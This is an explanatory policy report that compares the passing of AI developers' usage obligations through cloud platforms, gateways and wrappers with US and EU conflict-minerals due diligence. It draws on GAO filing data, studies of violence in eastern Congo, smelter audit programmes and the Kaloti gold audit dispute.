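# Enforcing AI safety obligations through resellers and wrappers: evidence from mineral supply chains

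## How an obligation travels along a mineral chain and an AI chain

AI safety obligations are the rules and promises by which AI developers try to keep their models from doing harm. The developers that matter most here are frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the most capable models. Many people use these models only through another firm's product and never deal with the developer. That firm may have bought its access from a cloud platform or a reseller. An obligation that starts with the developer then has to pass through several companies before it reaches anyone who could break it.

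Manufacturers have had this problem for longer. Since about 2010, governments and industry bodies have pressed the makers of phones, cars and jewellery to find out whether mining the metals in their products funded armed groups or involved abuse. This work is called due diligence, and it means looking for, reducing and reporting harm linked to a firm's supply chain. Most of it has focused on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold (3TG), and much of it on mines in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo and neighbouring countries.

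### The two chains

Tantalum is used in the capacitors of phones and laptops. Miners, often working by hand, dig the ore and sell it in small lots to a trader. The trader sells to an exporter, who combines the lots and ships them abroad to a smelter. The smelter turns the ore into metal, a component maker turns the metal into capacitors, and a brand sells the phone. Real chains usually have more firms than this between smelter and brand. Each step is a tier, counted from the firm that sets the obligation, so for the brand the component maker is the first tier and the mine is the fifth. The smelter mixes ore from many mines, and nobody can tell from the finished metal which mines it came from. From the smelter onward, traceability (the ability to establish where a good came from through every tier) depends on paperwork.

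The AI chain begins with the developer. A cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure may run the model on its own machines and sell access to it. Next may come a gateway, which offers many developers' models through one connection and passes requests on, or some other reseller, with or without the developer's permission. An integrator then builds the model into a larger product or system for its own customers. The simplest such product is a wrapper, which puts its own interface and instructions around another company's model. The user is at the end of the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds the recipient, who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in it. A job applicant whose form a model ranks is a recipient, and a villager who lives beside a mine is in effect one too. The obligations exist largely to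 protect these people, who have not signed any of the agreements.

Few real AI chains are this simple. A wrapper may buy directly from the developer, and a cloud platform may also train its own models. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents for business relationships. They found about 9,700 organisations, in a structure they think is closer to a network than a line. In one entry, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft Azure. The search started from 36 large model providers and could not cover private deals, so the map is probably least complete among small resellers and wrappers, where an obligation is most likely to get lost.

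### Which way the obligation runs

In a mineral chain, the harm happens at the mine, before the brand has the metal. The brand's obligation therefore has to travel upstream, towards the mine, and each firm imposes it on its supplier by threatening to buy elsewhere. AI models mostly cause harm in use, so the developer's obligation travels downstream, towards the final user, and each firm imposes it on its customer by threatening to cut off supply.

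This reversal also affects how compliance can be checked. A brand wants to know where a batch of ore came from, which somebody could in principle have recorded at the time. A developer wants to govern conduct that has not happened yet. No certificate issued at the point of sale can show what a customer will type next year, so the developer has to keep monitoring use.

The financial incentives also differ. A smelter that ignores its customers' questions risks losing orders, so it has a reason to answer, though also a reason to answer falsely. A reseller that enforces a developer's ban, by contrast, has to turn away people who want to pay it.

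In one respect, an AI developer is much better placed to enforce obligations than a phone brand, which has no direct view of a mine's daily activity. Ore never returns to the mine, but every request to a hosted model goes back up the chain to computers that the developer or a cloud platform runs.

### One request, from the user to the model

Suppose someone asks a tax app whether she can deduct the cost of her home office. The app is a wrapper that buys model access through a gateway, which sends the request to a cloud platform. Before sending her question, the app adds a system prompt, a block of instructions that steers the model and takes precedence over the user's words. The model's developer may have placed its own instructions above that. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms can add instructions in these layers without seeing what others have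 added, while the user sees none of them.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | Her question, the answer, the app's own terms | The app's instructions, and often which model answered |
| Wrapper | Her account, her question, its own instructions, the answer | The developer's instructions, and what the gateway does with the request |
| Gateway | The wrapper's account, the text in transit, the model it selects | Who the user is, unless the wrapper sends that along |
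| Cloud platform | The gateway's account, the text its machines process | The user, and perhaps the wrapper too |
| Developer | On its own servers, the paying account and the text; behind a cloud platform, whatever the contract grants | The user, and what she does with the answer |

A wrapper's hidden instructions can change a model's answer in ways the user cannot notice. Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models by putting the same demographic facts about 50 groups in either the system prompt or the user's message. All six gave more biased descriptions of the groups when the facts were in the system prompt.

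The last row of the table depends heavily on the route. Under its March 2024 terms for customers on Google Cloud, Anthropic received usage data, such as volumes, but not the content of requests (Anthropic, 2024).

A developer that reads every request and response may still not see whether a wrapper follows its rules. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, telling an individual what to deduct on her own taxes is a high-risk use. A qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches her, and the wrapper must tell her that AI produced it. The text of the request doesn't show whether an accountant will review the answer. The wrapper knows, but it is also the firm that would have to pay the accountant. The disclosure doesn't have to name Anthropic or the model, so the user may never learn whose policy was supposed to protect her.

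### What the contracts ask for

A usage policy is a developer's set of rules for how its models may be used, and customers are bound to it by contract. A safety commitment is a public promise about the developer's own conduct, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Customers don't sign safety commitments, so a commitment reaches companies further down the chain only if the developer builds it into the model, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests, or makes it a contract term. One such term is the flow-down clause, which requires a buyer to impose the same terms on its own customers or suppliers. Mineral buyers use flow-down clauses to reach their suppliers' suppliers, and AI developers use them to reach their customers' customers.

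In the most thorough study of usage policies, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) of Stanford read the policies of 30 developers line by line, as of April 2024, and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, had six. All 30 developers banned unlawful content. Twenty-six explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, and only seven explicitly mentioned weapons. Klyman points out that the counts are a rough guide to strictness, since a single ban on everything illegal covers a great deal.

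Differences between developers' policies are a problem for a firm that distributes models from many developers. Klyman compared the policies category by category and found that Anthropic's agreed less than 60% of the time with the policy of each other developer whose models Amazon Web Services then distributed. Such a distributor can enforce a different set of rules for each model or apply the strictest rule in each category to all of them. Klyman found little evidence that distributors had set up tools to enforce the developers' policies.

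Evidence on enforcement by the developers themselves was also scarce. In a companion post on Stanford's website, Klyman reported that of the ten leading developers in a 2023 transparency index, three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users a justification when they did so. Others may have enforced their policies without disclosing it. The voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the White House covered publishing appropriate and inappropriate uses of their models, but not enforcement.

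The developers have since tightened their wording. Anthropic's policy now expressly covers customers who come through cloud platforms and authorised resellers, as well as the end users of products that integrate its model Claude. It bans unauthorised resale and requires any consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it is AI. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic may suspend a customer if one of the customer's users breaks the policy, and the customer must defend and indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims arising from such a breach. The customer must also answer reasonable requests for information about who it is and how it uses the service.

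Until October 2022, application developers had to wait for OpenAI's approval. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring them even to register, and relied on monitoring instead. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, require prior review and approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for an application that merely uses a model to power its features. In effect, OpenAI has reinstated advance approval for gateways and resellers but not for wrappers.

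True flow-down clauses are uncommon in these documents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include one for Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. The customer must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, leave OpenAI's indicators of AI origin in place, and require its own end users to do the same. More often, the developer holds the customer responsible for its users but lets the customer decide how to get them to comply. In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI held customers responsible for everyone who reached its models through their applications and barred them from allowing breaches of its policies. Anthropic's 2024 Google Cloud terms required only "reasonable efforts" to ensure that users complied. A reseller can also pass on the developer's original terms. A 2025 contract file from Carahsoft, which sells software to US government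 agencies, contains Anthropic terms that bind the buyer and its users to the usage policy.

Whatever the obligation's wording, the developer has direct leverage only over the next firm in the chain. If a wrapper's user misbehaves, the developer can cut off the wrapper, but then every other user of the wrapper loses the service too. If there is a gateway in between, cutting it off would affect many more users, so the threat is less credible. Klyman expects usage policies to influence companies, which are wary of legal risk, far more than the average individual. That seems right, and it means the policies are probably weakest in the last tier, where the use takes place.

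### The accountability horizon

A firm can hold another company to such terms only if it knows that company exists. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the point beyond which a firm cannot see along the chain the "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those partners deal with, but beyond that it may know nothing of the connections.

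Commercial habit is part of the cause. When Cobbe and colleagues wrote, AI providers made few if any checks on who their customers were or what they intended, used standard contracts for smaller clients, and billed by volume. Chains also change, since an application may call on different services depending on what the data contain. Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft funded, add that firms don't share what they know about risks, for confidentiality reasons, and that some risks appear only when one firm's technology is combined with another's.

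*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar picture. It treats the chain as a graph in which people working on one component typically know its immediate inputs and sometimes the inputs to those. It also shows that explanations of a model's decisions become less faithful as the chain they pass along grows longer and wider. Contract terms are a different kind of message, but they are probably not passed along much more faithfully.

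Cobbe and colleagues suggest bank-style identity checks on customers and technical monitoring of use. They expect monitoring to extend visibility along the chain by only a step or two. The developer of a hosted model may therefore be able to read what someone three tiers away writes without knowing which company that person is a customer of.

### The arithmetic of tiers

The length of a chain matters because each tier may fail to pass an obligation on. If each tier passes it on with probability *p*, independently of the others, the obligation gets through *n* tiers with probability *p* to the power *n*. With five tiers, it gets through 59% of the time if each tier passes it on 90% of the time, and 33% of the time if each does so 80% of the time. For it to get through all five tiers 90% of the time, each tier would have to pass it on about 98% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and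 nobody has measured *p* for either chain.

One way to improve the result is to skip tiers by checking a choke point directly. A choke point is a tier with few firms, through which most of the goods or traffic must pass, such as the smelters in the mineral chain or the cloud platforms in the AI chain. A brand that checks the smelter itself no longer depends on the component maker to pass the demand along, and three handovers remain beyond the smelter. A perfect check raises the 59% to 73% and the 33% to 51%. A check that fails as often as an ordinary handover raises them only to 66% and 41%, so most of the gain depends on the quality of the check. An AI developer that refuses a request on its own servers can do better still, because it needs no other firm to pass anything on. This only works for harms that show in the text. For the tax app's missing accountant, the developer still relies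 on every firm in between.

This calculation leaves out a good deal, and its result could be too low or too high. Careless firms may cluster in the same chains. If one chain in ten consists wholly of careless firms and the other nine of careful ones, each tier still passes the obligation on nine times in ten, but it reaches the end 90% of the time rather than 59%. On the other hand, people who want to escape a rule look for sellers who drop it, so the chains where the obligation fails may carry most of the harm. An obligation can also weaken along the way, as when a duty to comply becomes a duty to make reasonable efforts. Even if an obligation arrives intact, users may not follow it. If every wrapper copied the developer's bans into its own terms of service, *p* would be 100%, but users could still click "accept" without reading them.

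## What US companies found out under the conflict minerals law

Each year about a thousand companies tell the US government how far they got in tracing the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law passed in July 2010, requires these reports. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo were getting part of their money from the mineral trade, and Congress hoped that reducing that income would push them towards ending the conflict. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies, to write the detailed rule. The SEC adopted it in August 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

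The law doesn't ban any purchases. A company that discovers its money reached an armed group only has to report it, according to the news article *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. Companies that file must question their suppliers, many of which have no legal duty to answer. The filings are therefore a ten-year record of what companies learn when they send questions to suppliers several tiers away. An AI developer does the same when it asks a reseller about the reseller's customers.

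### From the first inquiry to the audit

Congress told its audit arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to assess the results. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of 18 reports, also sets out the procedure. A company first decides whether the rule applies to it. It does if the company files regular reports with the SEC and makes, or hires others to make, products that need one of the four metals to work or to be produced. The rule therefore covers a listed phone brand with tantalum capacitors in its phones, but it covers the firm that made the capacitors only if that firm also files with the SEC.

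The company then makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". The SEC required the inquiry to be sensibly designed and carried out in good faith, but didn't prescribe a method. The company only needs reasonably reliable statements showing which facilities processed the metal, and that the ore came from outside Congo and its neighbours or the metal came from scrap. If it has no reason to believe otherwise, it files a short form, called Form SD, and doesn't have to do anything more.

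A company that has reason to believe its metal came from the region must then carry out due diligence. It must trace the source and chain of custody, check whether armed groups benefited, and follow a recognised framework. Nearly all companies use the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Unless this work clears the metal, the company attaches a conflict minerals report to its form describing what it did.

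The last step is an independent private sector audit. The auditor gives an opinion only on whether the company designed its due diligence in line with the framework and whether it did what it described, not on where the ore came from. Since 2014, a company has needed an audit only if it chooses to call its products "DRC conflict free".

### How the rule lost force

The original rule would have made companies identify products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'" and post the list on their websites. The National Association of Manufacturers sued. In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but ruled that forcing companies to make this statement violated the First Amendment. Two weeks later, SEC staff announced that companies did not have to label their products, and that only companies that chose to use the "conflict free" label needed an audit.

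This gave companies a good reason not to volunteer it. In 2023, seven of 1,017 companies submitted an audit, and none of the 100 whose filings GAO sampled called its products conflict free. The Department of Commerce was supposed to assess how accurate the audits were, but GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) records that Commerce officials admitted they lacked the expertise. Commerce later reviewed the audits from 2016, then declined to do more until the SEC revised the rule. As of February 2026, it had reported no further action.

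In April 2017, after the final judgment in the case, the SEC's staff retreated again, saying they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the due diligence and reported only on their inquiry. The statement doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, so the duty formally remains. Some people in the industry told GAO that companies had taken the statement to mean there would be no penalties, and that some may therefore choose not to comply. Others had seen no change. Most companies still attach the full report, partly because it was unclear how to apply the 2017 statement, according to *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*, an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

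The rule still applied to the filings due on 1 June 2026, and Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026* lists no notable regulatory change since 2017. But the rule may not last much longer, because a repeal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *119 HR 7085 RH* (2026), came out of committee in March. On 2 June the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the requirements. The National Association of Manufacturers has made a similar request.

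The president can have the rule waived for up to two years by determining that this is in the interest of national security. Ending the rule looks harder, because that requires that armed groups no longer be directly involved in the mineral trade and benefiting from it. In June 2024, United Nations investigators reported that armed groups, including the rebel movement M23, still controlled the trade in one territory of North Kivu.

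### Ten years of filings

GAO drew random samples of the filings to see what companies had learned. It sampled 100 of the 1,005 filings for 2022 and 100 of the 1,017 for 2023. In 2023, one analyst recorded the answers to a fixed set of questions and a second checked them. The estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Each year's filings describe metals used the year before.

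The figures below, from GAO, are for the first step, the country-of-origin inquiry.

| Filing year | Companies filing | Reached a preliminary answer on origin | Concluded the metals might be from Congo or a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 30% | 4% |
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% | 29% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 49% | 25% |
| 2017 | 1,165 | 53% | 32% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 56% | 38% |
| 2019 | 1,083 | 50% | 35% |
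| 2020 | 1,057 | 58% | 42% |
| 2021 | 1,021 | 66% | 41% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% | 35% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% | 47% |

Companies improved sharply in the second year, then slowly and unevenly. The rise from 49% in 2015 to 63% in 2023 is statistically significant and comes almost entirely from companies that now think their metals might be from the region, which suggests they were looking harder or being more candid. The fall in the number of filers is harder to interpret. SEC officials attributed it to things like mergers and companies leaving the stock market, while people in the industry also mentioned the low risk of enforcement.

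Due diligence, the more demanding step, produced fewer answers. GAO found that 79% of filing companies performed it in 2015, and that 67% of those could not confirm the source of their minerals. The share that could not determine the origin was 53% in 2022, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023), and 62% in 2023.

With samples of about 100, chance is a plausible explanation for any difference between two years of less than roughly 14 points. The rise from 53% to 62% may therefore be due to chance, and the earlier fall from 67% to 53% is borderline. The share of companies that performed due diligence also rose, from 79% in 2015 to 94% in 2023. The share of all filers that tried and failed went from about 53% to about 58% over those eight years, which is no sign of progress.

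The share that traced their minerals to the region has also fluctuated. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2020) put it at 37% of companies performing due diligence in 2017, 35% in 2018 and only 17% in 2019. SEC staff could not explain the drop. By 2023 the share was back to 33%.

Congress cared most about whether the mineral trade financed armed groups. In 2015, about 97% of the companies that performed due diligence could not determine whether their minerals had done so. In 2023, 15% said they could, and every one of them in the sample reported that its minerals had not benefited armed groups. Yet the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between January 2021 and April 2023 and found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 55% of small-scale gold sites. The figure for the other three metals was 35%. Some companies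 may have avoided these mines, but a company that suspects its minerals benefited armed groups can also report that it could not determine the answer, without being penalised.

Congress made 2024 the last year in which GAO had to report, so this official series ends with the 2023 filings.

### Why the answers did not come back

In 2023, 95% of companies sent their suppliers a questionnaire, usually the same industry template, asking which smelters had processed the metal. A supplier that doesn't know has to ask its own suppliers, and so on up the chain, and the answer has to come back the same way. The filings describe failures at each point. Even if each tier passed on 90% of questions and 90% of answers, only 59% of questions would get through five tiers, and only 35% would bring back an answer.

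Of the companies that surveyed their suppliers in 2023, 42% reported a response rate below 100%. Some distributors refused to respond, saying they had not manufactured anything. A gateway could make the same argument about a developer's usage policy, since it built neither the model nor the app.

Other suppliers send answers of little use, and 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate ones. Some suppliers list the smelters behind everything they sell, because that is easier than working out which smelters supplied the parts a particular customer bought. Many of the smelters on the list may therefore have nothing to do with that customer's products. Two-thirds of companies named complex supply chains or the lack of product-level information as a problem. One company may deal with about 1,000 suppliers, and some electronic parts go back and forth between two or three factories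 before moving on.

Brands struggle to trace minerals beyond the smelter partly because smelters treat the countries they buy from as commercially sensitive. Some audit programmes therefore publish only a risk category for each smelter, or one combined list of countries for all of them. A brand may know that its smelter passed an audit but not where its tantalum came from. Smelters themselves rely mostly on documents, which GAO warned may be open to fraud. Many of the smelters' direct customers are not covered by the SEC rule, and some smelters give this as a reason for not taking part in audits.

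In *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, Kim and Davis (2016) studied the first reports filed under the law, from more than 1,300 companies. Almost 80% could not determine their minerals' country of origin, and only 1% could certify themselves as conflict-free. Companies that operated in many countries, or had large and dispersed supply chains, were less likely to declare their products conflict-free. Big companies usually have more suppliers to deal with, but their size may also help them. Company representatives told GAO that the largest buyers have the purchasing power to make suppliers cooperate.

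The House Financial Services Committee leaders cite an estimate that complying with the law cost $709 million and took six million staff hours. Their source is an August 2015 newspaper article, so the estimate can only cover the first years.

### Violence, gold and the miners

Whether the law helped people in eastern Congo is a separate and much more disputed question. For its 2024 report, GAO compared the territories that the law was likely to affect most with the remaining territories, month by month from July 2004 to December 2022. The first group consisted of the territories in three provinces where Congo's president had banned mining from September 2010 to March 2011, and any others with a mine in the conflict zones on a 2011 US State Department map. The model controlled for lasting differences between territories, events that affected all of them equally in a given month, mineral prices,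 rainfall, and earlier and nearby violence.

GAO found no evidence that violence had fallen. Violence had spread in the affected territories with small-scale gold mines, where the average territory's chance of at least one violent event in a month was 43% to 95% higher than the average before the law. GAO found no such spread around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. It also compared eight neighbouring countries with artificial counterparts, built from data on similar countries that the rule did not cover, and found that the law had probably made no difference to violence there.

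Academic researchers had reached similar results. In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, Parker and Vadheim (2017) found that up to the end of 2012, looting of civilians increased and battles shifted towards gold-mining areas. They argued that the law drove armed groups away from mines that had paid them, and that the groups looted to make up the loss. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More Legislation, More Violence?*, found that fighting, looting and attacks on civilians all increased in territories with a typical number of gold mines. Bloem (2023), in *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, estimated that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo through 2016.

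Gold was the obvious alternative for armed groups. It is valuable and easy to carry and melt, whereas the other three ores leave the mine with surrounding rock that can help identify their origin. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the SEC rule does not apply. Smuggling is also profitable because a legal exporter of small-scale gold could lose 12% or 19% of its value to taxes, fees and transport, depending on the province. The law therefore made the other three minerals harder to profit from but left the gold trade almost untouched. Stricter checks by AI developers could similarly move misuse to resellers and models that nobody monitors.

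The SEC's staff criticized GAO's analysis in a letter, which GAO printed with its replies. They objected that GAO measured the law's effects from July 2010, when Congress passed it, even though companies disclosed nothing until 2014. The staff also listed other events that could have changed the pattern of violence, including the mining ban, a boycott by electronics companies from April 2011 and the M23 rebellion of 2012 and 2013. The law covered all of eastern Congo, so in their view GAO had no proper comparison group. They added that researchers may simply have recorded violence around mines more thoroughly once the mines drew international attention.

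GAO replied that companies and governments had begun to act as soon as the law passed, and that the boycott and the ban were responses to it. It reran the model without the years after 2016, and without a local source that had improved the recording of violence, and the results for gold held up. It also replaced its causal language with the term "association".

GAO used the Congolese president's mining ban to decide which territories counted as affected, so its model cannot separate the effect of the ban from that of the American law. If the president would have closed the mines anyway, part of the harm came from the ban rather than the law. Some observers at the time thought a mass rape near the mines that summer had prompted the ban.

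Much of the disagreement arises because studies start at different dates. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik and colleagues, 2024) starts in 2014, when companies began to file. It found about 35% fewer conflicts in the mining regions of Congo and its neighbours, relative to other regions. GAO rejected that figure because the study combines Congo with its neighbours and has no data from before the law. The study also found that conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely around gold mines. Most likely, the boycott and the ban caused much of the early damage, conditions later improved around some tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and conditions around gold mines worsened throughout.

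The harm to miners is easier to establish. Bloem found that the number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in the data fell by between 42% and 51%. Bloem suggests that losing their income gave some workers more reason to join armed groups, and 70 researchers and observers made the same point in an open letter in 2014. For a distant company, the cheapest way to be sure about Congolese ore is to stop buying it. A Rwandan mining minister told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market rather than a "conflict-free" one.

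### The case for the rule, and Europe's version

Defenders of the rule point out that it was never likely to end a war by itself, and experts told GAO the same. Armed groups also tax crops, households and roads, and M23 earned an average of $27,000 a month from people carrying goods through a single border crossing into Uganda. The defenders think the rule should be judged by whether it changes how companies and their suppliers behave.

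Some evidence suggests that they do. In 2023, 79% of filing companies used data from programmes that audit smelters, and one company had removed every smelter that did not conform. The rule gave companies a reason to demand audits, although some smelters have since withdrawn from them. One organisation that helps trace minerals in Congo, Rwanda and Burundi recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in one year and rated 159 highly serious. Without such schemes, many of these incidents would probably have gone unrecorded. A 2020 study found that households near mines with traceability schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers and saw more of the state's mining officials, but did not feel safer.

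Officials in Kinshasa credited the rule with drawing international attention to the conflict. Congolese officials also told the US Agency for International Development that the law had cut armed groups' income and raised government revenue. They have an interest in saying so, since the government taxes legal exports. But they also govern the country the law was meant to help, and they wanted the law to continue.

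The European Union instead put the duty on companies that import the four metals or their ores. Its Conflict Minerals Regulation, passed in 2017 and fully in force since January 2021, requires them to identify and reduce the risks in their supply chains, to the OECD's standard. The regulation covers conflict-affected and high-risk areas in general, so a company cannot avoid it just by ceasing to buy from central Africa. A tantalum importer is also much closer to the smelter than a phone brand is, so its questions pass through fewer firms. But a company that imports finished phones has no duty under the regulation for the tantalum inside them. The American rule covers phone brands that file with the SEC, but they are several tiers from the smelter.

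## Audits of smelters and refiners

A phone brand that gets no useful answer from its suppliers can try to check the smelters directly. Most brands don't contact smelters themselves, according to industry participants GAO interviewed for its 2023 report. They rely on shared audit programmes. The best known is probably the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, run by the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body with more than 500 member companies. An independent auditor visits a smelter or, for gold, a refiner. If it passes, the initiative adds it to a public list of conformant smelters, where companies can look up the names their suppliers have given them.

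### Why the smelter

Only a few hundred smelters and refiners stand between the thousands of mines and traders that supply ore and the thousands of manufacturers that buy the metal. The Responsible Minerals Initiative calls this tier the "pinch point". *The Responsible Minerals Initiative* (Gabos, 2026) explains that buyers acting together have enough leverage to influence smelters, but less over the traders and mines upstream. One audit can also serve every buyer, so the smelter doesn't have to answer the same questions hundreds of times.

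Smelters are also audited because they are the last place where the origin of ore can be checked. Ore arrives in lots, each with papers stating where it came from. Until the ore is smelted, an auditor can compare the lots with the purchase records, and a laboratory can sometimes test whether the ore matches its stated origin. GAO reported in 2016 that the industry was working on this kind of chemical "fingerprinting" as a check on the documents. But exporters have often mixed ore from several mines before it reaches the smelter, so the smelter is not the best place to check origin.

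### What an audit involves

The auditor checks whether the smelter has a working system for finding and dealing with the supply-chain risks listed in the OECD's guidance. These include support for armed groups, bribery, money laundering, unpaid taxes, and serious abuses, such as forced labour, in mining, transport or trade. The audit does not certify the metal itself. An AI equivalent would be a certificate that a reseller has a procedure for vetting its customers. It would have some value, but it wouldn't prove that the reseller had ever turned a customer away.

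Preparation for the visit includes training, a confidentiality agreement and a due diligence checklist that the smelter fills in. On site, the auditors walk through the plant, interview managers and review documents. They verify the countries of origin, look more closely at material from conflict-affected and high-risk areas, and examine a sample of transactions.

An audit sample is likely to catch common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If 5% of a smelter's purchases are illicit and the auditor picks 50 at random, there is a 92% chance that the sample includes at least one illicit purchase. If only 1% are illicit, the chance falls to about 40%. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the auditor can recognise an illicit purchase from its papers. A larger sample doesn't help if the papers are good forgeries.

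The initiative has several checks on its auditors. It approves individual auditors and their firms, requires a senior auditor to lead every team, sends observers to shadow some audits, and puts each report through three rounds of quality review. If a smelter passes, it gets a letter and a place on the conformant list, and a summary report is made public. If it fails, it isn't added to the list, but it gets a corrective action plan, free technical help and, in some cases, extra time.

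Conformance applies to one metal at one facility. Nikon's *List of 3TG Smelters and Cobalt Refiners* (2026), for instance, has two entries for Mineração Taboca in Brazil, one for tin and one for tantalum. Conformance also depends on a valid audit, so the smelter must be audited again when the current audit expires. The standards change more slowly than the list. The current standard for tin and tantalum dates from 2017, and the initiative plans a formal revision in 2027.

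The initiative accepts other organisations' audits of gold refiners, namely those under the programmes of the Responsible Jewellery Council and the London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), the trade body for the wholesale gold market. This saves refiners from duplicate audits, but a "conformant" refiner may have been audited under another body's rules.

The initiative and the International Tin Association wrote joint criteria for tin smelters, and both audited smelters against them from 2023 to 2025. The initiative then stopped, citing limited uptake, and now uses only its own standard. The association still offers audits against the joint criteria to "maintain audit choice". Having a choice is convenient for smelters, but it could also let them pick the easier audit, although there is no sign in this case that either one is easier.

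### How many smelters have passed

Company filings give an idea of how far the programme reaches. Colgate-Palmolive (2026) got a response from every supplier it surveyed. As of 26 May 2026, 67% of the smelters those suppliers named were either conformant or "active". Active smelters have entered the audit process but not finished it, so the share that had passed may have been lower.

This percentage covers only Colgate-Palmolive's supply chain. It is a share of smelters rather than of metal, so a small refiner counts as much as a very large one. Suppliers also often name smelters unrelated to a particular customer's orders, so the share for the company's own products could be higher or lower.

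### Bottlenecks

The programme is voluntary, and smelters whose customers fall outside the American rule have less reason to join. Others cannot join. *Smelters of Interest* (2026), a guide from the compliance software company Assent, gives the example of African Gold Refinery, which is under US sanctions and cannot take part in the audit programme. Excluding such a refinery protects the list's reputation, but it also means that the programme's auditors never inspect it.

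Qualified auditors can be scarce, particularly when a programme is new. In February 2013, a month after the LBMA issued its guidance for auditors, its list of recommended auditors had two names. The LBMA responded by accepting any independent, certified auditor with the right credentials, which made audits easier to get but left it with less control over who performed them.

A more lasting problem is that auditors depend on the same upstream documents as the smelters, with the same risk of fraud. In its 2016 report, GAO warned that multiple levels of processing add to that risk and possibly to the cost. Ore or crude metal may pass through a mill, a treatment plant and a first refiner before it reaches a smelter the brand knows of. The initiative now also offers audits to many of these firms, including traders and recyclers. This closes some gaps but loses part of the advantage of a choke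 point, which is that there are few firms to audit.

Even a competent auditor with honest documents may not be free to report what the documents show. The best evidence comes from a gold audit in Dubai, because a London court later examined the audit's emails and drafts.

### The Kaloti audit

In February 2013 Kaloti Jewellery International, the largest gold refiner in Dubai, hired the Dubai office of the accounting network Ernst & Young (EY) to audit its due diligence for 2012. The audit was meant to satisfy the LBMA and the Dubai Metals and Commodities Centre (DMCC), a government body that both regulated and promoted Dubai's gold trade. Amjad Rihan, an EY partner, led the audit.

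According to the judgment in *Rihan v. Ernst & Young Global Ltd and others* (Kerr, 2020), EY's team visited Kaloti on 5 March 2013 and learned that about 40% of its transactions by value were in cash. The team put the cash total for 2012 at about $5.2 billion. Kaloti had bought around two tonnes of gold for cash from customers who had no account and no adequate papers. The auditors also saw about four tonnes of what looked like silver bars. Osama Kaloti, a member of the family behind the business, used a scanner to show that the bars were more than 85% gold. He said the supplier had coated them in silver because Morocco limited gold exports.

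EY later accepted in court that the Moroccan gold gave reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering. The documents alone would not have revealed the deception. Customs papers in Dubai correctly described the metal as gold, but a Kaloti manager said the Moroccan export papers described it as silver. The auditors found out because someone at the refinery told them, apparently without thinking it was a problem.

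EY was to write a confidential management report with its detailed findings and risk ratings. Kaloti was to publish a compliance report on its own performance, and EY was to publish an assurance report on whether Kaloti had described that performance fairly. The public would therefore learn about the silver-coated gold only if Kaloti disclosed it or if EY publicly objected that Kaloti had not.

On 9 June EY gave Kaloti a management report that rated the company "high risk" overall. A DMCC official had already asked whether auditing January to March 2013 instead of 2012 would improve the rating. Two senior EY managers suggested relabelling the audit a "gap analysis" and starting again with a later period. The DMCC instead changed its rules during the audit so that the overall rating would appear only in the confidential report, and low-risk failures would count as full compliance in the published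 one.

Rihan thought the Moroccan gold was a "zero tolerance" breach, the most serious category. Under the LBMA's guidance, an auditor who found one had to tell the refiner's management within 24 hours and inform the LBMA's chief executive. EY's regional general counsel argued that the duty didn't apply, partly because EY Dubai was not on the LBMA's list of auditors. Rihan refused to sign the reports with the wording EY proposed, and EY replaced him in August.

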